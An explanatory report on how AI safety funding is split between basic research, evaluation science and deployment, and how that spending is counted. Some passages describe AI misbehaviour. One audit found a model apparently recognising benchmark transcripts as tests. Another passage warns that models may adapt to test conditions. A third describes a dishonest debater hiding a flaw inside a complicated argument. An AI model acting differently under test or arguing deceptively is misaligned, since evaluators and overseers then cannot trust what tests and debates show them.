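# How AI safety funding is divided between basic research, evaluation science and deployment

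## Three kinds of work and how spending on them is counted

AI safety funding is the money that foundations, governments, companies and investors put into making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend and limiting the harm those systems can cause. Some of it goes to researchers who study how the systems work, some to people who test them, and some to the filters, monitors and support schemes around systems already in use. There is no agreed set of accounts, and each funder that publishes figures uses its own categories, so a complaint that evaluation gets too little can be right or wrong depending on what the speaker counts as evaluation.

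### What the money buys

Basic safety research is work on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, without aiming at a particular product. One example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, broke the internal activity of one of those models into millions of separate patterns and found that many of them matched recognisable ideas. One pattern tracked the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. The researchers wanted to learn how such a model represents ideas, not to meet a customer's need. That knowledge would later help them check a model for dangerous behaviour.

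Evaluation science is research on how to measure AI systems: whether a test measures what its designers meant it to measure, how uncertain the result is, and whether the result predicts behaviour in use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets a fairly demanding standard for the field. It calls for theories stated as testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results and remain valid outside the laboratory, and refinement of those instruments over time. For example, a standard test runs the code that a model writes and checks that it works. Monitoring after release might then reveal that users misunderstand the working code and apply it wrongly. Researchers would respond by building a test of how legible the code is and using it to help evaluate the next model.

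Applied deployment work covers deployment safeguards and adoption funding, which have little in common except that both concern systems in use. Deployment safeguards are protective measures such as monitoring, filters, assurance and cyber defence. A typical project is a classifier, a smaller model that reads each request to a public chatbot and blocks those that seek help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Adoption funding pays for AI to be built, bought and used. Examples include a voucher that lets a small firm rent computing time at a discount and a grant to a hospital for buying a diagnostic system.

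The same budgets often also fund capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and fieldbuilding, which supports people and institutions through fellowships, training programmes and new organisations. A fellow may go on to any kind of safety work, so fieldbuilding needs to be counted separately.

### Two confusions that move the totals

People often use "evaluation" for both the science of measurement and the running of tests. Running existing tests on particular models is a testing service, and it can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that when Stanford University ran HELM, its large suite of language-model tests, once on 30 models in 2022, access to the commercial models cost $38,000. Testing the open models took 20,000 hours on A100 chips, the Nvidia processors then common in AI work. Older tests ran on a personal laptop in a few hours.

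Designing the HELM benchmark suite was research, but running the finished suite on next year's models would cost more money without, by itself, showing whether the suite measures the right things. An organisation that tests every major release can therefore double its "evaluation" spending without improving its methods. Counting this testing will make evaluation science look well funded, even though spending on the research itself may be far too low. The two are hard to separate in practice because the staff who run tests also fix and redesign them, and few budgets record how they split their hours.

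Confusing safeguards with adoption distorts the comparison more, because adoption funding can be much larger. One subsidised data centre may cost more than all the safeguard projects in the same national programme. If an analyst counts both as "deployment", that category will seem far larger than research and evaluation combined, and the total will rise and fall with industrial policy. Without adoption funding, safeguards may be the smallest of the three. Anyone claiming that deployment spending has overtaken evaluation spending therefore needs to specify which kind of deployment spending they mean.

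### How the standard statistics would sort it

Governments already have a method for classifying research spending. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) is the seventh edition of a guide that national experts first drew up in the Italian town of Frascati in 1963, and statistical offices around the world follow it. (The OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy states.) An activity counts as research and experimental development, or R&D, only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. R&D then divides into three types:

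- Basic research seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view".
- Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but towards a specific practical aim.
- Experimental development draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, in order to make new products or processes or improve old ones.

These do not match basic safety research, evaluation science and applied deployment work one for one: all three pairings fail, some worse than others.

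Basic safety research comes closest to matching an OECD category. The OECD defines basic research as work with no particular use in view, but it includes "oriented basic research", which people carry out in the expectation that it will yield a broad base of knowledge for solving recognised problems. Most interpretability and alignment theory (the study of how to give an AI system the goals its makers intend) fits that description. Some work that funders call basic does not. For example, a statistician would class an effort to stop one family of chatbots from flattering its users as applied research, because it has a specific practical aim.

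Evaluation science can fall into more than one category of the scheme. A theory of what "honesty" could mean in a language model and how to observe it may be basic research, while a better test of honesty for legal chatbots is applied research. Weidinger and colleagues want the field to move towards "use-inspired basic research", a phrase they take from Stokes (1997) for work that seeks fundamental understanding of questions that arise in practice. The OECD has no such category. It advises classifying each project by the expected use of its results, and suggests asking how soon the results might find an application and how broad the range of applications is.

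The OECD manual is most helpful on testing, where it distinguishes R&D from routine work in almost exactly the way that evaluation science differs from a testing service. For example, it counts investigating new ways to measure temperature as R&D, but not keeping daily temperature records. For laboratories that check products against standards, the R&D figures exclude routine testing and benchmarking but include the time staff spend devising new or substantially better test methods.

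Deployment safeguards are also only partly R&D. R&D includes developing original security techniques but not using standard security checks, so inventing a new kind of filter would count but operating it would not. If the filter fails against a new attack and engineers have to do more research, that work counts as what the OECD calls "feedback" R&D. Most adoption funding does not count as R&D. Public computing capacity may or may not count, because the R&D budget includes government money for research equipment but not subsidies for firms that merely use AI. In fieldbuilding, a doctoral student's research is R&D, but an ordinary vocational course and the work of raising and distributing grants are not.

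Interpretability work done to inform a release decision is the hardest to classify. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns a model's internal activations into readable text. A pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used the method and found signs that the model identified the exchange as a test in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of real-world traffic. Inventing the method was oriented basic research. Applying it to one model to decide on a release looks like a testing service. But the finding concerns whether benchmarks predict behaviour in use, a central question of evaluation science.

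The manual contains precedents for both answers. By convention, the first three phases of a clinical trial, which precede a drug's approval, can count as R&D, while later trials count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. An AI company could argue by analogy that everything it does before release is research. The example of the product-testing laboratory suggests the opposite. A more general rule from the OECD seems more useful here. Under this rule, a secondary activity such as testing counts as R&D if it primarily serves research, but not if it mainly meets another need. Developing an audit method would therefore count as research, and the tenth audit with the same protocol would count as testing. The first audit is a borderline case that accountants could reasonably classify either way.

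### The counting rules

To compare two figures for safety funding, readers need the year, period and status of each, where status means the stage the money has reached between forecast and spending. Status causes the most trouble. The budget chapter of the OECD's *Frascati Manual* lists seven stages of public funding, from early forecasts through the parliamentary vote to obligations (sums committed during the year) and finally expenditure. Countries differ in which stage they can report, and the OECD's priority is that they use one consistently.

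Published figures for private funding also don't always show what was spent. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research and fieldbuilding, obtained that sum in "funding commitments" during 2025. A commitment is a promise, often for several years, so the figure may differ from what FAR.AI received or spent in 2025. Some published figures are less firm than commitments. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a survey of current donors, takes its figure of $100 million for one year's giving by the grant-maker Macroscopic Ventures from a job advertisement. For Longview, which directs other donors' money, the bulletin estimates a full year by doubling the rise in a total on Longview's website, from $89 million at year-end to $266 million in June. Both figures are reasonable guesses, but neither should be counted as payments.

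Large grants run for several years, so annual totals depend on how the money is assigned to years. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, long the field's biggest donor, gave about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A list by award date would show $11 million in 2021 and nothing afterwards, while spreading the grant evenly would show $2.2 million a year. When a parliament authorises a government programme once but budgets for it over several years, the OECD counts the money in the years in which it is budgeted, so that a ten-year commitment does not inflate the total for a single year.

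In-kind support is computing time, model access or staff time that someone gives in place of cash. The OECD excludes in-kind transfers, such as donated laboratory equipment, from its expenditure totals because they involve no payment, but it lets countries report their market value separately. The same treatment suits AI, where donated access can be worth a lot and its price is often subjective. Such support is easy to miss in cost figures. The $38,000 bill for HELM, for example, leaves out part of what the work would have cost researchers who had to pay for access, because Anthropic and Microsoft let the researchers run their models free of charge.

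Some grants are undisclosed, so a sum of public grants is a minimum. It may also misrepresent how funding is divided if funders disclose some kinds of work less often than others. The *AI safety funder bulletin* could not put a total on non-public AI safety grants, and had only a reported figure of around $1 billion for total giving in 2025.

Regranting, where one funder gives money to another to distribute, can also lead to double counting. The OECD warns against adding what organisations spend on their own research to what they pay others to do, because the same money appears again when the recipient spends it. Regranting is common in AI safety. For example, the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Adding both funders' lists in full would count that $5 million twice. Counting each dollar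 once, at its original source where possible, avoids this.

Classifying spending also needs a rule. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* covers 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, recommended for grants in 2025. Its author read each organisation's website briefly and assigned the whole organisation to one or two cause areas. This method works tolerably well for separating AI from biosecurity, but it would work badly for separating basic safety research from evaluation science, because many organisations do both. Spending on those two should be classified by project instead.

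### One budget, seven answers

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. A government commits $60 million in cash to an institute over three years, and the institute pays it out as follows.

| Payments, $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safety research | 3 | 8 | 13 | 24 |
| Evaluation science | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Testing service | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
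| Deployment safeguards | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| All cash | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

AI companies also donate computing time worth $15 million, all of it for running tests. The institute sends its $24 million for basic research through a university consortium, which publishes its own list of grants. The minister announced the institute as part of a $240 million AI package. The other $180 million subsidises computing for firms. What share goes to evaluation?

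| Rule | Evaluation, $ million | Total, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, evaluation science only | 12 | 60 | 20% |
| Three years, testing included | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Year 1 payments, evaluation science only | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Year 1 payments, testing included | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Three years, testing and donated computing included | 45 | 75 | 60% |
| Three years, evaluation science only, consortium grants counted twice | 12 | 84 | 14% |
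| Three years, evaluation science only, whole AI package as the total | 12 | 240 | 5% |

The answers range from 5% to 70%. Only the double count is wrong; the other six are accurate answers to different questions. The first row is the right one for judging whether the science of measurement is funded, provided spending on testing is shown beside it. The first-year rows can mislead because a new institute can hire testers and start work within months, while research grants take longer to award. This makes evaluation appear to have crowded out basic research, although over the full three years this institute spends twice as much on basic research as on evaluation science.

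### Who has paid

From about 2015, philanthropists provided almost all of the field's funding. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, soon became the largest donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2019. The field was fragile because it had so few donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its Future Fund, which had been giving to AI safety for less than a year, stopped immediately, and some recipients had to return money.

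Governments entered the field in 2023. That April, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States set up its own institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the standards agency NIST. Canada and Australia later set up institutes too. In one hand-collected dataset of 323 events in the field's history, government funding overtakes philanthropic funding around this time, though the comparison mixes multi-year budgets with individual grants.

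AI companies already employed safety researchers, but in late 2023 they also began to fund outside researchers on some scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a fund of over $10 million in October, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants that December. Foundations that hold shares in AI companies, such as the OpenAI Foundation, have since become another source of funding, one that grows with the value of the industry.

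Investors also fund safety work. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in 2025. Venture capital can fund the same experiments as a grant, but investors receive a stake in future profits. The OECD excludes equity investments from government R&D budgets because the state receives a financial asset in return, and a total of safety grants excludes venture capital for the same reason.

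## The argument that evaluation science lags behind deployment

Since 2024, several measurement researchers have argued that organisations adopt AI systems faster than anyone can establish what those systems do in use. They add that the common tests have weak validity and that case-by-case testing does not scale, and they conclude that funders should pay for better methods and for institutions to maintain them. A reader could accept the premises and still doubt the conclusion, because a shortage of good tests may not come from a shortage of money.

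### From adoption to methods

Organisations are adopting AI rapidly. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which the share of companies using AI in at least one business function rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024. US federal agencies reported 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the number in 2023, and labelled over 10% of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Buyers do not always keep the right to check what they buy. One prominent law school nearly signed a licence for a generative AI product that would have barred the school from any "test or review" of the system, and the vendor dropped the clause only after last-minute negotiations.

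There is less evidence that evaluation has failed to keep up. Rising adoption means a lag only if evaluation has grown more slowly, and these adoption figures come with no matching series for evaluation. The closest substitute is a count cited by Weidinger and colleagues: by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. That count is nearly three years old, and it describes what evaluations covered, not how many there were.

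Ho and colleagues point out that the US Department of Homeland Security listed 26 "rights-impacting" AI applications in 2024, including facial recognition and traveller screening, but did not mention AI in its 2025 evaluation plan. Federal law requires this plan for the department's most rigorous studies. The department may still have tested those systems, since procurement rules and White House memoranda also require testing.

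The complaint about validity mainly concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or abusive, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using the system. Most benchmarks for generative AI score a single answer to a single question, so they can only measure first-order effects. If a vendor reports that its system makes false statements 11% of the time, an office manager would still need to know whether staff notice those statements, correct them, or copy them into the next document.

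Even for first-order effects, a good score may not predict performance in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Its chapter on testing concludes that current methods do not reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave.

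The usual alternatives to benchmarks are audits and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its flaws. These can be much closer to real conditions, but they are hard to repeat at scale. A serious red-team exercise needs people who know the subject, the language and the likely attackers, and it produces findings about only one version of one system. Generative AI makes testing at scale harder because people use the same model for many purposes and it can answer the same question differently each time. If every hospital and bank commissions its own test, they pay repeatedly for results that nobody can compare.

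The last step in the argument is spending on shared methods. Weidinger and colleagues support it with examples from other fields, including car safety, where they cite an estimate that regulation in the United States saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the road safety agency enforced standards and forced recalls as well as measuring cars. The campaigner Ralph Nader gave much of the credit to enforcement. Better crash tests without those powers might have saved far fewer people.

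The Royal Statistical Society's *Post-election briefing* (2024) describes a closer precedent. In the early 1990s Britain was funding many medical trials but had no clear centre of expertise in weighing their results against costs. The National Health Service set up its Health Technology Assessment Programme in 1993 to fill that gap. The society calls the programme "a massive success", though it doesn't give a measure, and wants AISI to do something similar for AI.

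### What funders would be buying

The proposals address the same problem in different ways. The Royal Statistical Society wants a unit of statisticians and data scientists inside AISI to develop new methods. Weidinger and colleagues want shared platforms, auditing tools and lasting institutions. Schwartz and colleagues want testing hubs that can run field tests, in which hundreds or thousands of volunteers use a system over several sessions while researchers record how the volunteers adapt to it.

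*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the most developed plan for such a hub, a forum called FRAME based at Virginia State University. FRAME would give the same scenario to a panel of people and to a scripted program that chats with the system automatically. The scripted runs would show how the system performs under ideal conditions, and the panel would show what happens when people misunderstand it, work around it or give up. The difference between the two would estimate how far a laboratory score overstates performance in use.

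*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* includes qualified examiners, tests at every stage of a system's life and a more efficient process for agreeing on those tests. The 2026 post appeared on the OECD's AI blog with a disclaimer that it has no official status.

| Source | What the money would buy | Who would pay | Sum named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Statistical Society | A methods unit of statisticians and data scientists | AISI | None |
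| Weidinger and colleagues | Shared platforms, auditing tools, institutions | Not specified | None |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Testing hubs, field tests, red teaming | Not specified | None |
| Schwartz and Waters | Participant panels, a testing sandbox, published indicators | Sponsors, through paid tiers | None |
| *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* | Examiners, tests throughout a system's life, an agreed process | AI actors in general | None |

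The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is not in the table because it makes no specific policy recommendations, a point the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page about the report. People who cite it in support of more evaluation funding are drawing their own conclusion from its findings.

The lack of a sum matters because "too little" is a claim about an amount. The only cost available is Stanford's for running HELM in 2022. Even at an assumed $4 an hour for the chips, the whole run would have cost about $118,000, or less than $4,000 per model. That is a large sum for a doctoral student but a trivial one for a government. HELM is also a set of fixed tests of the kind these authors consider inadequate. They want panels, field studies and permanent staff instead, and give no estimate of the cost.

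Some of the advocates also stand to benefit. Schwartz and Waters both work with Civitaas Insights, the firm that manages FRAME, and both co-wrote *Reality Check*, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of the same idea. FRAME says that sponsors may choose questions but have no say over methods, analysis or publication. That rule is sensible, but a forum that depends on sponsors may still end up studying what they care about. FRAME's methods also need the validation that its founders find missing elsewhere. Its panels work through stand-in scenarios rather than their own jobs, and the 2026 paper postpones the formulas for its indicators.

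The *five-step roadmap* instead presents reliable evaluation as a way to increase trust in AI and therefore adoption. This gives a ministry that mainly wants companies to use AI a reason to pay for evaluation. It might also shift the work towards tests that reassure buyers and away from tests that would give them reason to wait.

### Three instruments that failed or ran out

Three well-known instruments, two of them benchmarks, had problems in 2026. Their cases offer a way to check whether a lack of funding was the cause.

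SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software developers screened its problems for faults. In February 2026 the company published an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 could be much lower, because OpenAI audited the problems it had reason to suspect were faulty.

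OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The two defects make each other worse, because when a test rejects correct solutions, a model that passes may have memorised the one solution the test accepts. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

Underfunding explains only part of the benchmark's problems. More paid reviewers would probably have caught some of the flawed tests, although one round of professional screening had already missed them. Contamination occurred because the problems and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code. Doubling a public benchmark's budget could leave contamination unchanged. Companies also advertised their scores, which gave them an incentive to do well on this benchmark and made the problem worse.

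FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult original problems by mathematicians, the hardest of which make up a section called Tier 4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, kept most of the problems private. In June 2026 it published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, down from 50. OpenAI had financed much of the benchmark's development, so the errors did not come from the lack of a sponsor. A more likely cause is that very few people can check a research-level problem and those who can have other work to do, though higher fees would buy some of their time.

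The corrected version did not stay useful for long either. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models. The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections cannot explain such a large gap. Models got better at mathematics, which shortened the benchmark's useful life but does not make it invalid.

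METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has the clearest shortage of long test tasks. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate requires both tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. By May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

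The money and time needed to catch up are easy to underestimate. If the time horizon doubles every four months, close to AISI's May 2026 estimate for a stricter version of the measure, it would grow from 16 hours to 128 hours in a year. METR would then need tasks of around 128 hours, more than three working weeks each. For 50 such tasks, with three skilled people attempting each one at $100 an hour, the human attempts alone would cost $1.9 million. More money would help, but the attempts would still take at least three weeks, on top of months of task design, and the models would keep improving in the meantime.

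| Instrument | What went wrong | What more money could fix |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Flawed tests; problems leaked into training | Some of the flawed tests |
| FrontierMath | Errors in problems; Tier 4 saturated | Errors, if qualified checkers have time |
| METR's time horizon | Too few long tasks | Much of the shortage, with a delay |

These cases support a narrower claim than the one advocates usually make. Money for maintenance, review and new tasks would have reduced all three problems, but two of the instruments already had well-funded backers, and evaluation is not short of money everywhere. By one 2024 count, it received 68% of Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety. All three instruments also measure capability under laboratory conditions, so even without these problems, a hospital could not learn from them what happens when its nurses start using a model.

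### Measurement from inside the industry

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that paying for better tests treats the symptom. It starts from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation about monetary policy that once people know which number they will be judged by, they work on the number and neglect what it stands for. AI developers train and market their models with benchmark scores in view. A new benchmark comes under the same competitive pressure and becomes less reliable in turn, so replacing benchmarks helps only briefly.

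Gasser and colleagues cite an example from outside AI: Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI company could do the same on purpose, but Gasser and colleagues worry more that models may adapt to test conditions without anyone telling them to. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 gives that worry some support, because it found signs that the model recognised some benchmark exchanges as tests.

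The claim that every metric inevitably decays is too strong. A benchmark shapes training only if its content, or something very similar, reaches the people or programs that train the model. An outside body can slow the decay a great deal by writing its own problems, keeping them secret and retiring them after use. The model might still recognise the style of a test, but that would not give it the answers. FrontierMath also does not fit the theory neatly, because models can saturate a mathematics test simply by learning mathematics.

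Gasser and colleagues' proposal is more useful to a funder than the theory behind it. They want bodies that mainly do meta-evaluation, which means checking whether evaluations still measure what they should. These bodies would watch for sudden jumps in scores, leading systems bunched near the top, and benchmark gains without matching gains in use. Every major evaluation framework would lapse unless someone revalidated it, and several evaluators with different incentives would check one another. This work fits Weidinger and colleagues' definition of evaluation science, since they too want researchers to refine their instruments over time. The two groups disagree over who should receive the money. Gasser and colleagues would be wary of any grant that leaves evaluators inside the competition they are supposed to judge.

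*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further, claiming that developers are "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety through self-evaluation because they have commercial reasons to release. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is a partial counterexample, since the company exposed serious faults in a benchmark it had released itself. But the flawed tests had been marking correct solutions as wrong, so OpenAI lost little by disclosing them. A better test of the claim would be whether a company would publish, just before launch, an audit that made its own model look more dangerous.

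*Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, by David Manheim, defends the use of flawed evaluations. Manheim is head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast, so he has a professional stake in the subject. He was not replying to Gasser and colleagues, and he concedes most of their points about contamination and companies that teach to the test. But he argues that policymakers will make decisions anyway, and that if they ignore imperfect tests, they will rely on impressions and whatever industry tells them, which he thinks is worse.

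He is right if the regulator knows the test's error rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a poor test flags 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A pass still lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 6.6%, so a regulator who knows the error rates is better off with the result than without it. A regulator who reads a pass as proof of safety may be worse off, because they could release a model they would otherwise have held back out of caution.

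Manheim accepts the condition, saying that even bad evaluations are informative, "especially when those receiving the information understand what is being evaluated", but he describes current reporting as "a mess". Many companies do not disclose which version of a model they tested or how they tested it. His position, like that of Gasser and colleagues, therefore implies funding something other than more tests. Reporting standards and published error rates cost much less than a field study, and the more expensive work is hard to use without them. He also wants someone to decide in advance how to act on a result, because information that changes nobody's actions has no value in the formal sense.

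### Learning through use

People who favour deployment can accept nearly everything above and draw the opposite conclusion. If laboratory tests predict real use so badly, they can argue, the information has to come from real use. OpenAI calls its version of this policy iterative deployment. The company argued in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that no amount of research and testing can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so learning from real use is an essential part of making systems safer. It added in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that gradual releases give the public and its institutions time to adapt, which they would not have if one very powerful system followed a long period without releases.

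Simple arithmetic supports their argument when harms are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, testers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one case, while a service that handles ten million a day would produce around a hundred cases on its first day. Rare harms in medicine can also emerge after release. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports to a US database of adverse events helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17.

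Real attackers are also hard to simulate. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers inserted malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations during 2025. The paper uses the figure to argue for continued evaluation after release, but a company could equally use it to argue for early release.

Delaying deployment can also do harm. If a tool would help doctors or shorten the wait for a benefit payment, an extra year of testing leaves people without that help, and safety evaluations don't record the loss. Governments make this argument about whole economies. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House's strategy, identifies slow adoption by large, established organisations as a bottleneck and calls for a "try-first" culture. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) calls on public bodies to scan for promising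 uses, pilot them and scale up what works. Governments can take either approach without neglecting measurement. The White House plan also calls for an evaluation ecosystem, as the *five-step roadmap* points out.

The weak point in this argument is that people learn from a technology's use only if someone records what happens. The vaccine finding depended on a reporting system that already existed when the first patients fell ill. AI mostly lacks such a system. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites figures that suggest fewer than half of organisations monitor their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small firms do. Gasser and colleagues report a March 2026 NIST finding that far more resources still go to assessing systems before release than to assessing their performance afterwards. The methods and vocabulary for monitoring are both immature.

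Casual feedback cannot replace formal evaluation. Researchers at Stanford worked with Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor on a randomised trial of a generative AI tool for handling benefit claims. Claims reviewers liked the tool, and results improved compared with historical figures. An ordinary pilot would have ended there and been judged a success. But the trial did not show the time savings the researchers expected, although it suggested that the tool might make decisions more consistent between reviewers. Ho and colleagues conclude that user satisfaction is necessary but not sufficient evidence for buying a system.

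Learning through use also works badly for two kinds of harm. Some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill, build up slowly, and no single user may notice anything worth reporting. Others, such as a model helping someone release a dangerous pathogen, are too severe to wait for and learn from afterwards. The case for learning through use is therefore strong for a writing assistant or a benefits tool, where people can see and reverse mistakes, but weak for the capabilities that worry safety researchers most.

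For the many systems in between, evaluation depends in practice on whether deployment budgets include money for it. In the United States they often do not. A federal commission recommended letting agencies spend a small fraction of their programme administration budgets on evaluation, but Congress left this out of the Evidence Act of 2018, which requires agencies to plan evaluations. Ho and colleagues note that fewer than five of the Treasury's more than 100,000 staff work full-time on evaluation.

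The advocacy group Results for America has since proposed setting aside 1% of programme funding for evaluation. Under that rule, a $200 million AI roll-out would include $2 million to test whether it worked. The group proposed this rate for federal programmes in general, and a system that screens travellers or decides benefit claims might well need a higher one.

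## The argument that evaluation draws money from basic safety research

Some safety researchers argue that funders already spend too much on finding out how dangerous AI systems are and too little on making them safe. A good test can show that a model deceives its users or would help someone build a weapon, but it doesn't fix the model, and nobody has to act on the result unless a law or the company's own rules require it. If a funder's budget is fixed, money spent on tests also reduces what is left for research that might find a fix.

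### Direct work and investment

Thomas Barnes tried to quantify this complaint in 2024 using Open Philanthropy's grant database. He classed its technical safety grants as either "direct" or "investment." Direct grants fund research that aims to make systems safer, such as interpretability, robustness and alignment theory. Investment grants, which include forecasting, fieldbuilding and evaluation, are meant to help later, through better-informed decisions or more researchers. Most of the money went to investment grants. Barnes worried that funders would come to understand very well how and when dangerous systems emerge, but that developers would still build them.

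The distinction is useful, but its labels are a little misleading. Barnes counts theory as direct, although a theorem may take years to affect a real model, while a test result can delay a release next week. His distinction is closer to one between work that changes the AI system and work that changes what people know about it. By that standard, much interpretability research would belong with evaluation.

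A lopsided split also doesn't prove that evaluation took money from basic research, because that money might not have gone to basic research otherwise. By Barnes's rough count, Open Philanthropy's other technical grants fell by about $51 million between 2022 and 2024. Redirecting all of its 2024 evaluation grants to that other work would have made up less than half of the fall.

### Why Resolution bets on theory

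Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, helped found Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research, in 2026. His co-founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. They think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years. They doubt that the experimental methods of AI companies can justify confidence before a company trains such a system.

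Irving explained the doubt to Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. All of the companies' evidence comes from models that are not yet superintelligent, trained largely on tasks that people can still check. Good behaviour on those tasks may not carry over to harder ones. Around 2022 Irving worked at DeepMind on a chatbot called Sparrow, which was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. When the team then trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving allows that more capable models may generalise better, but he thinks the companies rely too heavily on this. The same doubt applies to evaluation, because a good result on today's model is only weak evidence about a much more capable one.

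Researchers can use theory to study systems that don't exist yet, for example by writing down a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and asking whether a method of supervision would work on it. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that honesty will be the winning strategy. Irving describes a failure in which the dishonest debater makes an argument so complicated that neither side can find the flaw. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the judge has no particular reason to agree. If theorists could prove that some version of debate avoids this problem, the proof would cover debaters stronger than any that exist now, provided its assumptions held.

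The history of this example doesn't quite support the case for theory, though. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, discovered the problem in experiments with people arguing over physics questions. She found and fixed several other flaws in the rules of debate before she got stuck on this one. Theorists can now describe the failure easily, but nobody has a good solution.

Resolution is also betting on automation. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system working on theorems gets a clear signal of success. Irving thinks this could make theory easier to automate than experimental research, where it is harder to tell whether a result is progress. Resolution plans to spend heavily on computing and to use theory and experiment to catch errors in each other. Its founders admit that their proofs will concern simplified cases and that automation may not work in time.

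Irving mainly criticises the AI companies, not evaluation itself. He says they do hardly any theory, so money for theory pays for work they are not already doing. He still considers tests for dangerous capabilities important, and he left AISI for family reasons. Resolution also expects some of its own results to be warnings, and its researchers want to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles to alignment. Such a warning would not oblige anyone to act, which is the same weakness critics see in evaluation.

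### Research for the case where current methods fail

OpenAI has made a related case for outside research, although it has a large experimental programme itself. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (February 2026) announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, AISI's fund for independent researchers. OpenAI argued that companies are well placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing, but have no advantage in many other kinds of research. It wanted outsiders to pursue ideas that would still be useful "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

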